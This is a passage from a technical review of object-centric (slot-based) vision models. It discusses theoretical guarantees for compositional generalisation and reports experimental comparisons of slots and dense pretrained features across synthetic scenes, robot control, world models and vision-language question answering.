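Reading the table from bottom to top shows the effect of dropping each assumption in turn. Dropping the fixed starting slots lowered the reconstruction score from 0.92 to 0.79. With random starting slots, the same image can produce different codes, which makes the consistency loss hard to minimise. Dropping the consistency loss as well lowered the slot score from 0.92 to 0.83. Dropping additivity after that made little difference, as expected from the theory, because the encoder was already failing. No version combined the consistency loss with the standard decoder, so the table does not show how much additivity matters when the encoder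 is trained with that loss.

These scores leave out runs in which Slot Attention failed to separate the objects in familiar images. Wiedemer and colleagues identified these runs by visual inspection and excluded them to study generalisation alone. The scores therefore don't measure how often Slot Attention succeeds in separating the objects.

### Choosing which recombinations to allow

Random recombination can produce impossible scenes, such as one with two backgrounds. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, use explicit rules for mixing codes. When the latents represent attributes of a face, each position in the new code takes its latent from the same position in one of two images' codes, so the face gets exactly one nose. When the latents represent objects, the new code can combine any latents from either image, up to the usual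 number in a code.

Jung and colleagues found that the original consistency loss can become small even when the drawings don't match their codes, because the codes of all images move close together. For instance, making every code ten times smaller divides the squared distances by 100, even if the drawings are no better. They changed the loss so that the code of each drawing must be closer to its intended code than to the codes of other images. They also used a separate, pretrained image generator to penalise unrealistic combinations.

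With the same architecture and objectives, changing only the mixing rule can make the network separate attributes, objects or both. The inductive bias is then mostly in the mixing rule, along with whatever the image generator learned from its own training data. For objects, Jung and colleagues report results comparable to the best specialised methods.

### Occlusion, shadows and reflections

The second and third theorems require the one-slot-per-pixel condition to hold for every combination. If two objects can each affect the same pixel, then in some combination that pixel will depend on both. Strictly, the guarantee therefore covers only objects that stay in separate regions of the image. The shapes in the experiment could move around most of the image, and Wiedemer and colleagues removed the images in which the shapes came too close together. Each remaining image meets the condition, but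 the set is now missing some combinations, while the theorem assumes that it contains them all.

Occlusion also breaks additivity. Suppose a grey cube with brightness 0.5 stands in front of a white ball with brightness 1. The correct brightness where they overlap is 0.5, but adding the two images gives 1.5. An additive decoder cannot remove the hidden part of the ball, because it renders the ball independently of the cube's position. Shared masks can remove the hidden part, so practical slot decoders use them despite losing the guarantee. If the cube hides the ball completely, the image does not determine where the ball is, so f has no inverse.

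Shadows and reflections cause similar problems. A ball's shadow on a cube depends on the positions of both objects, and so does the reflection of one object in another. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that their theory also excludes indistinguishable objects, because swapping them leaves the image unchanged and f is no longer one-to-one. Both theories also assume a fixed number of slots, although one attraction of slot-based networks is that this number can vary.

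### Allowing objects to interact

Later work relaxes the ban on interactions. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that the parts of one object interact in more complex ways than separate objects do. A car can move without changing the street, but its front half cannot move far without its back half.

They measure the complexity of an interaction by its order:

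- Order 0: no pixel responds to both slots. This is the condition in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*.
- Order 1: a pixel may respond to both slots, but changing one slot does not alter the pixel's response to the other, so ∂²fₙ/∂zₖ∂zⱼ = 0. This is the additive case.
- Order 2: changing one slot may alter the pixel's response to the other, but only at a constant rate, so all third derivatives that involve both slots are zero.

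Order 2 allows some reflections. Let z₁ be the shininess of a cube and z₂ the brightness of a cylinder reflected in it. A pixel on the cube could then have the value

fₙ = a(z₁) + b(z₂) + c z₁z₂

so that it responds more strongly to the cylinder when the cube is shinier. The number c is the same for all combinations, which means the training images can determine it and the formula then extends to combinations they don't contain.

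Brady and colleagues prove, for n up to 2, that a suitable autoencoder can separate the slots and extend them to new combinations if separate objects interact at most at order n and no object can be divided into two parts whose interaction is that simple. They expect the result to hold for higher orders. However, they only allow interactions between objects that are polynomials with fixed coefficients, and no polynomial can exactly reproduce the sudden jump at the edge of an occluding object.

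In practice, they encouraged this structure rather than imposing it exactly. They used a flexible Transformer decoder, in which each pixel divides its attention among the slots, and penalised attention to more than one slot. For two slots, the penalty is the product of their shares, so it is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a split of 0.9 to 0.1. On simple sprites and CLEVR6, the Transformer separated objects better with the penalty than without it. Preliminary results were comparable to those of Slot Attention, which has a more explicit bias towards objects.

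### Why the structure is harder to build into an encoder

Many of today's most successful vision models learn an encoder without training it to invert a decoder. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) ask whether this makes the models worse at generalising to new combinations. They call a method generative if it finds an image's latents by inverting a learned decoder, and non-generative if it relies on the encoder alone. A generative method may still use an encoder to speed up the inversion.

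Additive structure is easy to impose on a decoder. A designer can decode each slot separately and add the results, or penalise the size of ∂²D/∂zₖ∂zⱼ for every pair of slots. The constraint is the same for every data set, and the designer can also apply it to unseen combinations by recombining slot codes from the training images.

An encoder must compute the inverse of f, which generally has no such simple form. If an image had only as many numbers as there are latents, the inverse of an additive function would still satisfy a recognisable condition on its derivatives. But a 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers and may have only ten latents. Brady and colleagues prove that the condition no longer has to hold when there are d latents and at least d³ numbers in the image, so 1,000 numbers are enough for ten latents. For any choice of second derivatives at a given image, and almost any choice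 of first derivatives, there is an additive f for which some correct encoder has exactly those derivatives there. A penalty on the encoder's derivatives alone therefore cannot distinguish correct encoders from incorrect ones.

Some structure remains along the directions in which real images vary. In the example with the triangle and circle, the possible images form a two-dimensional surface in a 12,288-dimensional space. At each image, one direction along the surface corresponds to moving the triangle and another to moving the circle. To constrain the encoder at an unseen combination, the designer would need to know these directions at that combination, which requires knowing what the unseen images look like.

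Restricting the encoder's architecture has a related problem. Brady and colleagues prove that, when an image has as many pixel values as there are latents, any family of encoders that contains the inverse of every additive function and the sum of any two of its members can approximate any continuous function. Restricting the encoder to such a family therefore provides no useful bias. The paper also gives a weaker version of the result for larger images. A family of networks of a fixed, finite size does not generally contain the sum of any two of its members, so the result does not rule out every architecture.

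An encoder's task is easier when no pixel depends on two objects, because each pixel then needs to affect only one slot. The designer still doesn't know which pixels belong to which object, but a pattern with one slot per pixel is much simpler for a network to find.

### Animals in new settings

Brady and colleagues tested these predictions on realistic computer-generated images of 32 kinds of animal, with ten backgrounds and five textures or colours. Each of three versions of the data kept one type of combination out of training: animals with backgrounds (such as a penguin in a desert), animals with textures (such as a blue elephant), or pairs of animals.

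Two types of encoder learned from labels, and a third learned without them, as part of an autoencoder with the regularised Transformer decoder. A simple classifier then learned to predict the labels from the third encoder's slots for familiar images. An answer counted as correct only if both animals and the background were right. All three encoders scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations. The table shows their accuracy on new ones.

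| Encoder | Animal and background | Animal and texture | Pair of animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, with labels | 0.002% | 53.2% | 98.0% |
| Transformer, with labels | 0.008% | 64.8% | 95.9% |
| Transformer, without labels | 7.9% | 56.3% | 99.9% |

With new backgrounds, the encoder that used Slot Attention got fewer than one of the 32,000 test images right on average. The networks may have learned to use the background as a clue to the animal, which works only for familiar combinations. With new pairs of animals, all three did well. The animals in these images never cover each other, which is close to the case where the theory predicts an easier task for encoders.

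Brady and colleagues then used the decoder in two ways. In replay, the decoder renders images from random combinations of familiar slots, and the encoder learns to recover those slots. This is similar to the compositional consistency loss, except that the decoder stays fixed. In search, gradient descent adjusts the code of each new image, as Smith and colleagues did with rotated digits.

On new backgrounds, replay raised the accuracy of the encoder trained without labels from 7.9% to 83.4%, and search improved it further. Replay was not possible for textures, because each slot contained an animal together with its texture and the two could not be recombined. Search still clearly improved accuracy on textures, though it had some help from a penalty that favoured codes the classifier could label with confidence.

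Further comparisons suggest that the theory's exact structure is not essential. A more flexible Transformer decoder, without the penalty on attention, reached 78.5% after replay. Before search, a convolutional autoencoder without slots did about as well as the slot-based one, but it gained much less from search. Having slots therefore seems to matter more than strictly limiting their interactions, at least on these images.

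### The case for encoder-only models

The theory concerns what a designer can build into an encoder, but an encoder may still learn the right function from suitable data. Replay is evidence for this, because after replay the encoder handles new backgrounds well without the decoder. The extra training images in this experiment came from the decoder, but a graphics program or an image editor could also supply recombined images.

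Large-scale pretraining is another option. When Brady and colleagues replaced the first part of the encoder with a pretrained network, accuracy on new backgrounds improved, and the networks trained on the largest collections did well on both backgrounds and textures. Someone with enough data may not need the decoder's efficiency. But the pretrained networks differed in architecture and training objective as well as in data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of scale. The pretraining data may also have included animals in unusual settings, in which case the test combinations were not entirely new.

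Encoder-only models are also much faster to run. In these experiments, a training step for a batch of 32 images took about 55 milliseconds with a small encoder alone and 366 milliseconds with the decoder. Each search step took about 215 milliseconds per batch, so 750 steps take roughly five seconds per image. Replay takes less time overall because the encoder needs the extra training only once.

Finally, the advantage of decoders depends on objects interacting in the simple ways the theory allows. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that strong occlusion, complex shadows and reflections may break this condition, and that encoders might do better under other assumptions. Testing this on photographs is difficult because researchers would need to know every object, background and texture in each picture to keep particular combinations out of training.

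## How object-based representations generalise in experiments

The guarantees for new combinations assume, among other things, an additive decoder and objects that never overlap. Most slot-based networks and most images do not meet these conditions, so only experiments can show whether slots help in practice. The results depend on what is new about the test images, which may have familiar properties in new combinations, more objects than the training images, unfamiliar colours and textures, or a different background. A network that handles one of these changes may fail on another.

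### Early tests of disentangled codes and slots

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) found that disentangled codes were not enough for the more difficult forms of generalisation. These codes store properties such as shape and colour in separate latents, which had made them seem a promising way to handle new combinations. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), the 2021 study and another found that more disentangled codes generalised no better, and sometimes worse. Both studies used codes in which each latent was a single number, whereas a slot is a vector that describes a whole object.

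In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) asked whether networks fail on new combinations because the encoder gives them the wrong latents or because the decoder cannot draw them from the right ones. In his doctoral thesis, Tonnaer studied a network that had received some information about how its training images were related. Its encoder often produced meaningful codes for new combinations even when its decoder could not reconstruct them. By contrast, the decoders in capsule autoencoders and in Wiedemer and colleagues' additive autoencoder could draw new cases, but the encoders failed. A likely reason is that those decoders had the relevant structure built in, while an ordinary decoder has to learn it.

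Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, ran an early large test of networks that represent objects separately. They trained 250 networks on five sets of artificial images. The networks included Slot Attention, three other object-centric designs and, for comparison, ordinary variational autoencoders. They then altered each test image by recolouring one object, repainting one in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or adding a triangle where the dataset had none.

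When Dittadi and colleagues changed only some of the objects in a scene, the object-centric networks still divided the images into objects about as well as before. A small model that predicted each object's properties from its slot also remained mostly accurate for the unchanged objects. This is the hoped-for benefit of separate vectors, since a strange object should affect only its own slot. When they changed the whole scene, by cropping it, covering part of it with a grey square or adding more objects, the results varied greatly between networks and types of change. They did not test new combinations of familiar properties.

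### A test with new combinations

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They rendered scenes of three to six objects in three artificial worlds: CLEVRTex (simple shapes in realistic materials), Super-CLEVR (vehicles) and MOVi-C (scanned household objects).

An object in CLEVRTex has one of eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, which gives 192 possible objects. Kapl and colleagues reserved 20% of these for testing. The easy training set contained the other 80%, the medium set 40% and the hard set 20%, or about 38 kinds of object. Every shape, size and material in the test also appeared in training. For example, a test image might show a small teapot in blue denim when the training images showed small teapots only in other materials. The training sets differed in diversity, but each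 had 40,000 images.

MOVi-C used the same percentages. In Super-CLEVR, new combinations were no harder than familiar ones at these levels, so Kapl and colleagues reduced the training sets to 10%, 5% and 1% of the 2,688 possible vehicles.

To measure how useful each representation was, Kapl and colleagues trained a Transformer to answer questions about the images, such as how many small cones there are, by choosing from a fixed list of answers. The small version had two layers and the larger one had five. The dense features were 256 vectors per image from DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. To get the slots, they trained DINOSAUR to compress these 256 vectors into seven, enough for six objects and the background.

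The table shows accuracy on new combinations, and by how many percentage points it changed when slots replaced the dense features.

| Training set | Small model, dense | Change with slots | Larger model, dense | Change with slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5% | +7.0 | 85.4% | −2.9 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8% | +12.3 | 70.3% | +3.0 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0% | +5.6 | 55.4% | +0.1 |
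| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9% | −0.3 | 68.1% | −3.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0% | +1.6 | 63.0% | −2.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7% | +1.2 | 51.7% | +0.4 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5% | +1.0 | 60.0% | −0.8 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6% | +1.1 | 56.0% | −0.4 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4% | +1.6 | 54.0% | 0.0 |

With the small model, slots did better than dense features in eight of the nine cases, although the gains outside CLEVRTex were small. With the larger model, dense features matched or outperformed slots in almost every case. The dense features seem to have already contained the information needed for new combinations, but a two-layer model could not extract it as easily.

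### How far the headline holds

Kapl and colleagues conclude that object-centric representations are better in the harder settings, but their results support this only for the small model. With the larger model, slots and dense features scored about the same on the hard training sets, and neither did well. On hard MOVi-C, both scored 54.0%, compared with 48.0% for a model given only the questions, without the images.

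The results were similar with a second vision network, SigLIP2. Across both networks, slots were ahead in seven of the eighteen comparisons with the larger model, behind in ten and level in one. Only one of their leads was larger than a percentage point. On hard Super-CLEVR, the dense SigLIP2 features beat the slots by 0.8 points. The published tables give no margins of error, so differences this small are weak evidence for either approach.

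The paper also states that slots generalise better whenever data, diversity or computation is limited. The evidence for the claim about computation is good. With dense features, the question-answering model has to process 256 vectors instead of seven, so each training step takes about four times as much computation. On easy Super-CLEVR, dense features needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the best result with slots, and finished 3.5 points ahead after using three times as much. These figures leave out the 300,000 steps for which Kapl and colleagues trained each slot network.

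There is also fairly good evidence that slots help when data is limited. On easy MOVi-C, the larger model did better with slots than without them until it had all 40,000 images. The evidence is weaker when only diversity is limited, since the larger model then did equally well with and without slots.

One result suggests that the main comparison understates how well slots perform. With eleven slots instead of seven, the larger model scored 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8% on the easy, medium and hard CLEVRTex sets. It clearly beat dense features on the medium set and slightly beat them on the other two. Kapl and colleagues report this comparison only for CLEVRTex.

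### Compression, competition and perfect information

Slots might help simply because seven vectors are easier to work with than 256. Kapl and colleagues tested this by compressing the dense features in two other ways. One was k-means clustering, which needs no training. The other was a cross-attention layer, which learns seven weighted mixtures of the dense features while the question-answering model trains, without making the mixtures compete for patches. They also trained a model, which they call the oracle, on the true properties of every visible object. The table shows accuracy on new combinations in CLEVRTex with the larger model.

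| Input to the question-answering model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 42.0% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| 7 k-means vectors | 52.7% | 49.0% | 46.4% |
| 7 learned mixtures | 78.9% | 67.9% | 53.8% |
| 7 slots | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |
| 256 dense vectors | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| True properties | 99.2% | 97.5% | 76.2% |

Seven k-means vectors did far worse than seven slots, so compression alone does not explain the gain. The learned mixtures are a fairer comparison because they also adapt to the images. Slots beat them by 1.7 to 5.4 points on CLEVRTex, and by more with the small model. With the larger model, however, the learned mixtures did slightly better than slots on easy and medium Super-CLEVR.

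Some of the advantage of slots could also come from extra training, which none of these controls rules out. The slot networks trained on unlabelled images from each world before the question-answering began, while DINOv2 stayed fixed. Kapl and colleagues tried pretraining cross-attention in a similar way, but it worked poorly, and they say it may have needed more tuning.

The oracle results show that even perfect information about the objects is not enough for full generalisation to new combinations. After training on the hard set, the larger model scored 99.6% on familiar combinations but 76.2% on new ones. Its input stated each object's shape, size and material, so the errors must come from what the question-answering model learned, not from the vision network. With only 38 kinds of object in training, the model could have learned each kind as a whole rather than learning shapes and materials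 separately. Even perfect slots would not fix this problem, and making the question-answering model larger did not consistently improve results with the learned representations.

More varied training data helped far more than the choice of representation. Training on the easy set instead of the hard one raised the larger model's CLEVRTex accuracy by 30 points with dense features and by 27 with slots, while switching representations changed accuracy by at most three points. Nearly all the networks also did at least as well with 16,384 images from the most diverse set as with all 40,000 from the medium set.

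### New textures and lighting in robot control

Kapl and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar properties. A robot may also encounter surfaces and lighting that were absent from its training. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) tested slots on robot arms that learn by imitating demonstrations. A fixed vision network encodes the camera image, and a Transformer learns to turn the encoding into movements.

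The study compared 196 dense DINOv2 vectors with ten slots computed from the same network, and with Theia, a network that combines what several large vision models have learned. One version of the slots was trained on COCO photographs and another on videos of robots. A simulated arm performed simple tabletop tasks from the MetaWorld collection, and a real arm performed four tasks, such as stacking bowls in a pan and putting cans in a bin. The arms were trained in normal conditions, then tested with extra objects, new textures or, in simulation, different lighting. The table shows how often they succeeded.

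| Image features | Simulation, extra objects | Simulation, textures | Simulation, lighting | Real arm, extra objects | Real arm, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, DINOv2 | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Dense, Theia | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| Slots trained on photographs | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| Slots trained on robot videos | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

Slots were clearly better with new textures and lighting. On the real arm, each success rate comes from 48 trials, so the slots trained on photographs succeeded about 14 times with new textures and DINOv2 about four times. The arm's best result was 44%, compared with 56% under normal conditions.

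These differences are much larger than those in Kapl and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison is less controlled because the slot network had extra training and passed information from one video frame to the next. Chapin and colleagues also tried ten vectors from DINOv2 and a separate segmentation model, but these left out the objects' positions, and the arms did not learn to perform the tasks effectively. That test therefore does not show how much of the benefit comes from compression alone. In simulation, training the slots on robot videos improved performance with extra objects but worsened it with new textures and lighting, while on the real arm it helped with both types of change tested.

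### More objects than the slots can hold

Adding extra objects was the only change that sometimes made slots do worse than DINOv2. In simulation, the slots trained on photographs succeeded in 21% of trials, compared with 39% for the dense features they came from. Chapin and colleagues looked at which patches each slot covered and found that slots were merging objects. For example, the slot for the gripper also included features from irrelevant objects nearby, which corrupted the representation of the gripper.

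They then varied the number of slots, keeping the slot network fixed and training a new controller each time. With extra objects in the scene, success rose from 34% with four slots to 46% with ten and 60% with twenty. Without extra objects, it fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with more. The spare slots probably split objects into parts, which gave the controller more vectors to sort through. With twenty slots, extra objects made almost no difference, partly because the arm had become worse at the task without them.

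In 2020, Slot Attention could already segment scenes with more objects than it had seen in training. Acting correctly in such scenes is harder. In simulation with extra objects, Theia's dense features reached 65%, better than slot-based features with any number of slots tested. Chapin and colleagues suggest that training Theia to imitate a network that links images with text may have helped it ignore irrelevant patches.

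### New colours and shapes in world models

A robot can also use slots to plan. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, so a planner can compare actions before carrying any out. *Slot-MPC* (2026) reports that planning with slots is more efficient than planning with a representation of the whole scene. But *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies of slot-based world models, including *Slot-MPC*, had tested them only in conditions like those in training.

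Nazirjonov and colleagues compared three world models: one that predicts slots, one that predicts dense DINOv2 features, and LeWM, which describes the whole image with a single vector and learns without pretrained features. Their main task, PushT, involves pushing a T-shaped block into a target position with a small disc. The planner tries 300 action sequences in the world model and keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal. It then generates new sequences similar to these and repeats the process 30 times. In testing, the researchers changed one thing at a time, such as the block's colour.

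When objects had new colours, the slot model kept the highest success rate, while the dense model's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. In a second task, where a simulated arm moves a cube, slots and dense features were about equally robust. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features appear to be the main source of robustness. Even the small advantage of slots on PushT is hard to attribute to the slots themselves, because the slot model used DINOv3, a newer network than the dense model's DINOv2.

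All three models failed when the disc or the block had a new shape. An L-shaped block turns differently from a T-shaped one when pushed, and a model trained only on T-shaped blocks has little information about how an L-shaped one will turn. Giving the block its own slot does not supply this information. A change of colour does not affect the physics, so the model only has to recognise that it is the same block.

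### New backgrounds

The difficulty in Kapl and colleagues' tests came from new combinations of object properties, and unfamiliar backgrounds made almost no difference. On easy MOVi-C, the larger model with dense features scored 60.1% when the backgrounds were new and 60.0% when they were familiar. With slots, it scored 59.3% and 59.2%, respectively.

This seems to contradict Brady and colleagues' results with animals, where an encoder based on Slot Attention got almost every image wrong when familiar animals appeared on unusual backgrounds. The training data probably explains the difference. In Brady and colleagues' training images, the background was a clue to the animal. Kapl and colleagues restricted only the properties of the objects, so their backgrounds should not have given such a clue. Brady and colleagues also scored answers more strictly.

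In PushT, all three world models performed worse when the background colour changed, especially LeWM, which encodes the background and objects in a single vector. In the cube task, new background colours brought LeWM close to the 48% that random actions achieve, while the other two models stayed near their normal level. A separate slot for the background can therefore help, but pretrained dense features worked about as well in that task.

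### Slots in vision-language models

Researchers have less control over what is new in photographs, but they can use them to test whether slots keep enough information for everyday use. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) connected different vision networks to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about images. They could then run many tests without training a new model for each.

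The table shows accuracy with a language model of seven billion weights. VQAv2 consists of general questions about photographs, and the OOD-CV test uses photographs with unusual textures and backgrounds. In SugarCrepe, the model must choose between a correct caption and a similar one that, for instance, swaps the properties of two objects. Singh and colleagues' network, mFRESA, learns slots that can reproduce pixels, DINOv2 features and the directions of local edges.

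| Input to the language model | VQAv2 | OOD-CV | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 45.8% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| 7 slots, DINOSAUR with DINOv2 | 66.2% | 56.7% | 78.2% |
| 7 slots, mFRESA | 69.9% | 57.3% | 83.2% |
| 196 dense DINOv2 vectors | 74.9% | 58.4% | 88.1% |

Slots scored close to dense features on unusual textures and backgrounds, but random noise scored 51.0% on the same test, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Slots were further behind on general questions and on SugarCrepe. On NaturalBench, a set of difficult questions whose answers change with the image, dense features scored 9.9% and mFRESA scored 6.8%.

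The SugarCrepe result is disappointing for slots, because they are meant to keep one object's properties separate from another's. However, the test does not measure generalisation to new combinations, because the training photographs may have included similar combinations. The number of slots may also matter. Seven slots were enough for Kapl and colleagues' scenes, which contained at most six objects, but many photographs contain more, and the dense features have 196 vectors to hold the details.

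With a smaller language model of about three billion weights, slots had an advantage on one kind of question, about how many objects there would be if someone added or removed some. A slot-based network called FT-DINOSAUR scored 39.1% on these questions, and DINOv2 scored 37.0%. With the larger language model, DINOv2 scored 45.7% and the best slot-based network scored 42.3%. As in Kapl and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of slots disappeared when a more powerful model used the features.

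### Whether cleaner slots are more useful

Researchers usually judge slots by how closely their masks match the true objects. Dittadi and colleagues found that networks with better masks also gave more accurate predictions of object properties, but they used simple, artificial images.

To test whether better object masks improve planning, Nazirjonov and colleagues saved a slot network at different stages of its training and built a world model from each version. On PushT, planning success had a correlation of 0.96 with mask quality as measured by ARI. The gains levelled off once the slots separated the objects well. They levelled off much earlier in the cube task, partly because the score depends mostly on the large robot arm and very little on the small cube. A network also improves in other ways as it trains, so the correlation does not prove that better masks caused the better planning.

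Without further help, world models based on SlotContrast, a finished slot network that separates objects cleanly, succeeded in 84.7% of PushT trials. Those based on VideoSAUR, another finished network whose slots mix objects with the background, succeeded in 74.7%. The VideoSAUR models reached 85.3% once they also received the disc's position as numbers and were trained to predict hidden slots from visible ones. A system can thus perform well with poor slots if it gets the missing information in another way.

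Singh and colleagues found no such link in photographs. FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks of the four networks tested, overlapping the true objects by 34.5% on average, compared with 27.3% for DINOSAUR with DINOv2. But with the smaller language model, it answered 61.0% of VQAv2 questions correctly, compared with 63.8% for DINOSAUR. This may be because FT-DINOSAUR also retrained its vision network on COCO, which could have sharpened its masks but weakened its more general knowledge. Four networks are too few to establish a general rule about how mask quality relates to accuracy.

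Singh and colleagues also checked whether correct answers depended on the right slots. For each question about two objects, they found the two slots whose values most affected the answer and measured how well those slots' masks overlapped with the objects. Wrong answers scored zero. With the larger language model, DINOSAUR with DINOv2 answered 68.5% of the questions in this test correctly but scored 12.4% on the combined measure, so the overlap averaged about 18% when the answer was right. Another method of measuring a slot's influence gave lower scores for all six networks compared. The low overlap suggests that the language model often used slots other than those covering the objects it was asked about.

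## Whether large-scale training makes built-in object biases unnecessary

In several robustness experiments, dense features from a pretrained network performed as well as slots when the model using them was large enough. This result is relevant to an older dispute over whether designers should build objects into a network or have it learn them from large amounts of data.

### The case for structure and the case for scale

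Goyal and Bengio (2020) argue in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* that deep learning owes part of its success to biases such as convolution, and that it needs additional biases to cope with new distributions and learn new tasks from few examples. They call larger datasets and more computing power "important but insufficient".

Goyal and Bengio's main reason is that good results on familiar kinds of cases do not guarantee good results on different ones. Knowledge carries over only if something stays the same, so a learner needs an assumption about what that is. For example, E = mc² holds everywhere, whereas a rule that an economy grows by 5% a year may fit one country's records and fail when circumstances change. Goyal and Bengio suggest that networks should represent the world through high-level variables, such as objects and their properties, and should be built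 on the assumption that most changes affect only a few of these variables. If someone repaints a car, its colour changes, but its shape and the road stay the same.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues against building in knowledge of objects, space or symmetries. Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation have ultimately been the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed rely on human knowledge to improve their systems, but much more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Sutton considers the complexity of objects, space and symmetries endless, and recommends building in only the methods that can discover it.

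Sutton's argument is about which methods perform best in the long run. It does not establish that a network with enough computation will handle cases unlike its training data, which is Goyal and Bengio's concern. Their position is a hypothesis, and they say that how to implement and combine the proposed biases is an open question. They also count self-supervised pretraining (learning from unlabelled data through a task such as filling in hidden parts) as an inductive bias, so a network that discovered objects this way would be compatible with both views. The two views differ on how much a designer should specify in advance.

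### Cutting the objects out first

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that segmentation models have largely solved the problem slots were meant to solve. A segmentation model divides an image into regions, and the ones tested in the paper learned to do this from images with masks. On MOVi-E, a set of artificial scenes with 11 to 23 scanned objects, the best slot-based network, FT-DINOSAUR, had an average mask overlap (mBO) of 29.9%. HQES, a segmentation model trained on 151,000 images, reached 63.8%, and Segment Anything (SAM), trained on 11 million, reached 69.7%. Neither segmentation model had trained on MOVi scenes.

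They then used the masks to classify images, with a procedure called OCCAM that needs no further training:

1. A segmentation model or a slot-based network divides the image into masks.
2. For each mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the image around it and enlarges the crop to full size.
3. A pretrained encoder turns each crop into a separate code. In most tests this was CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions.
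4. A selection rule picks the crop that seems to show the main object, and a classifier names it.

The tests used images whose backgrounds are misleading or unusual. Waterbirds, for example, includes land birds in front of water, and UrbanCars includes city cars in the countryside. ImageNet-9 has a version with randomly swapped backgrounds, and part of ImageNet-D shows objects in unexpected places.

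The results depend heavily on the rule for selecting a crop. One rule picks the crop for which the classifier gives the correct class the highest probability, so it needs the correct label. Rubinstein and colleagues use this rule to measure the quality of the object codes and don't propose it for practical use. The other rule needs no labels and relies on how certain five CLIP models are about each crop. The table shows accuracy with a large CLIP encoder. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it shows accuracy on the group of images where the classifier was least accurate.

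| Source of masks | Selection uses correct answer | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | – | 83.6% | 87.2% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Yes | 92.1% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 57.7% |
| HQES | Yes | 96.0% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |
| FT-DINOSAUR | No | 83.8% | 95.2% | 84.0% | 52.4% |
| HQES | No | 86.8% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 60.4% |

When the correct class was used to choose the mask, HQES masks beat slot masks by 1.4 to 10.3 points. Without it, the margin was between zero and 8 points, and on ImageNet-9 both kinds of mask did worse than the whole image. The near-perfect scores therefore show what a classifier could achieve if something else selected the right region of the image. They may even overestimate this, because the selection rule can pick any crop that happens to resemble the correct class.

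OCCAM also beat CoBalT, a classifier that groups slots into concepts, by 1.9 points on Waterbirds and 20 on UrbanCars when both used a smaller convolutional encoder. But OCCAM's encoder was trained on CLIP's much larger dataset, and its selection rule again used the correct answer.

Removing the background also helps to check what a test measures. CounterAnimals compares photographs of animals in typical settings, such as polar bears on snow, with photographs of the same species in less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP was 15 points less accurate on the photographs with less common settings. The gap was still 8.5 points when the backgrounds were painted grey, so Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the photographs in the less common group are also harder for other reasons.

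They regard choosing the relevant object as the main unsolved step. They also found little evidence for two common claims about object-centric learning, that it needs fewer examples and that it helps to identify causes. They call for tests based on practical tasks. They also leave open how infants come to perceive objects without explicit teaching.

### Who decides what counts as an object

OCCAM still has a strong built-in bias towards objects. By design, its encoder processes each object alone. This separates objects more strictly than most slot-based networks do, because their encoders mix information between patches before the slots divide up the patches. OCCAM drops only the requirement that the network learn to find objects without labels.

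Part of the object bias has moved into the training data. HQES learned from COCO and EntitySeg, two collections of photographs with object masks. People outlined the objects in COCO, and they drew or corrected the early masks for SAM before the model generated most of the rest. These annotators had to decide whether a rider and a bicycle are one thing or two, and whether a shirt is separate from its wearer. A segmentation model learns its annotators' conventions. These conventions evidently carry over to some new images, since HQES did well on artificial scenes, but they may not suit a robot that needs to grasp a mug's handle rather than the whole mug.

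Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to avoid supervision with human-made masks. They point out that infants also learn from motion and depth, not just still images. This is a good argument for someone who wants a working system. But success with human-made masks cannot show whether networks learn to find objects from large-scale training alone. Testing that requires networks trained without masks or slots.

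### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether a network's dense features indicate which patches belong together. They kept each network fixed and trained a probe, a small classifier that receives the feature vectors x and y of two patches and calculates

P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

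The learned matrices W₁ and W₂ map each vector to a shorter one, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. W₂ equals W₁ except that some rows have the opposite sign, so the order of the patches doesn't affect the result.

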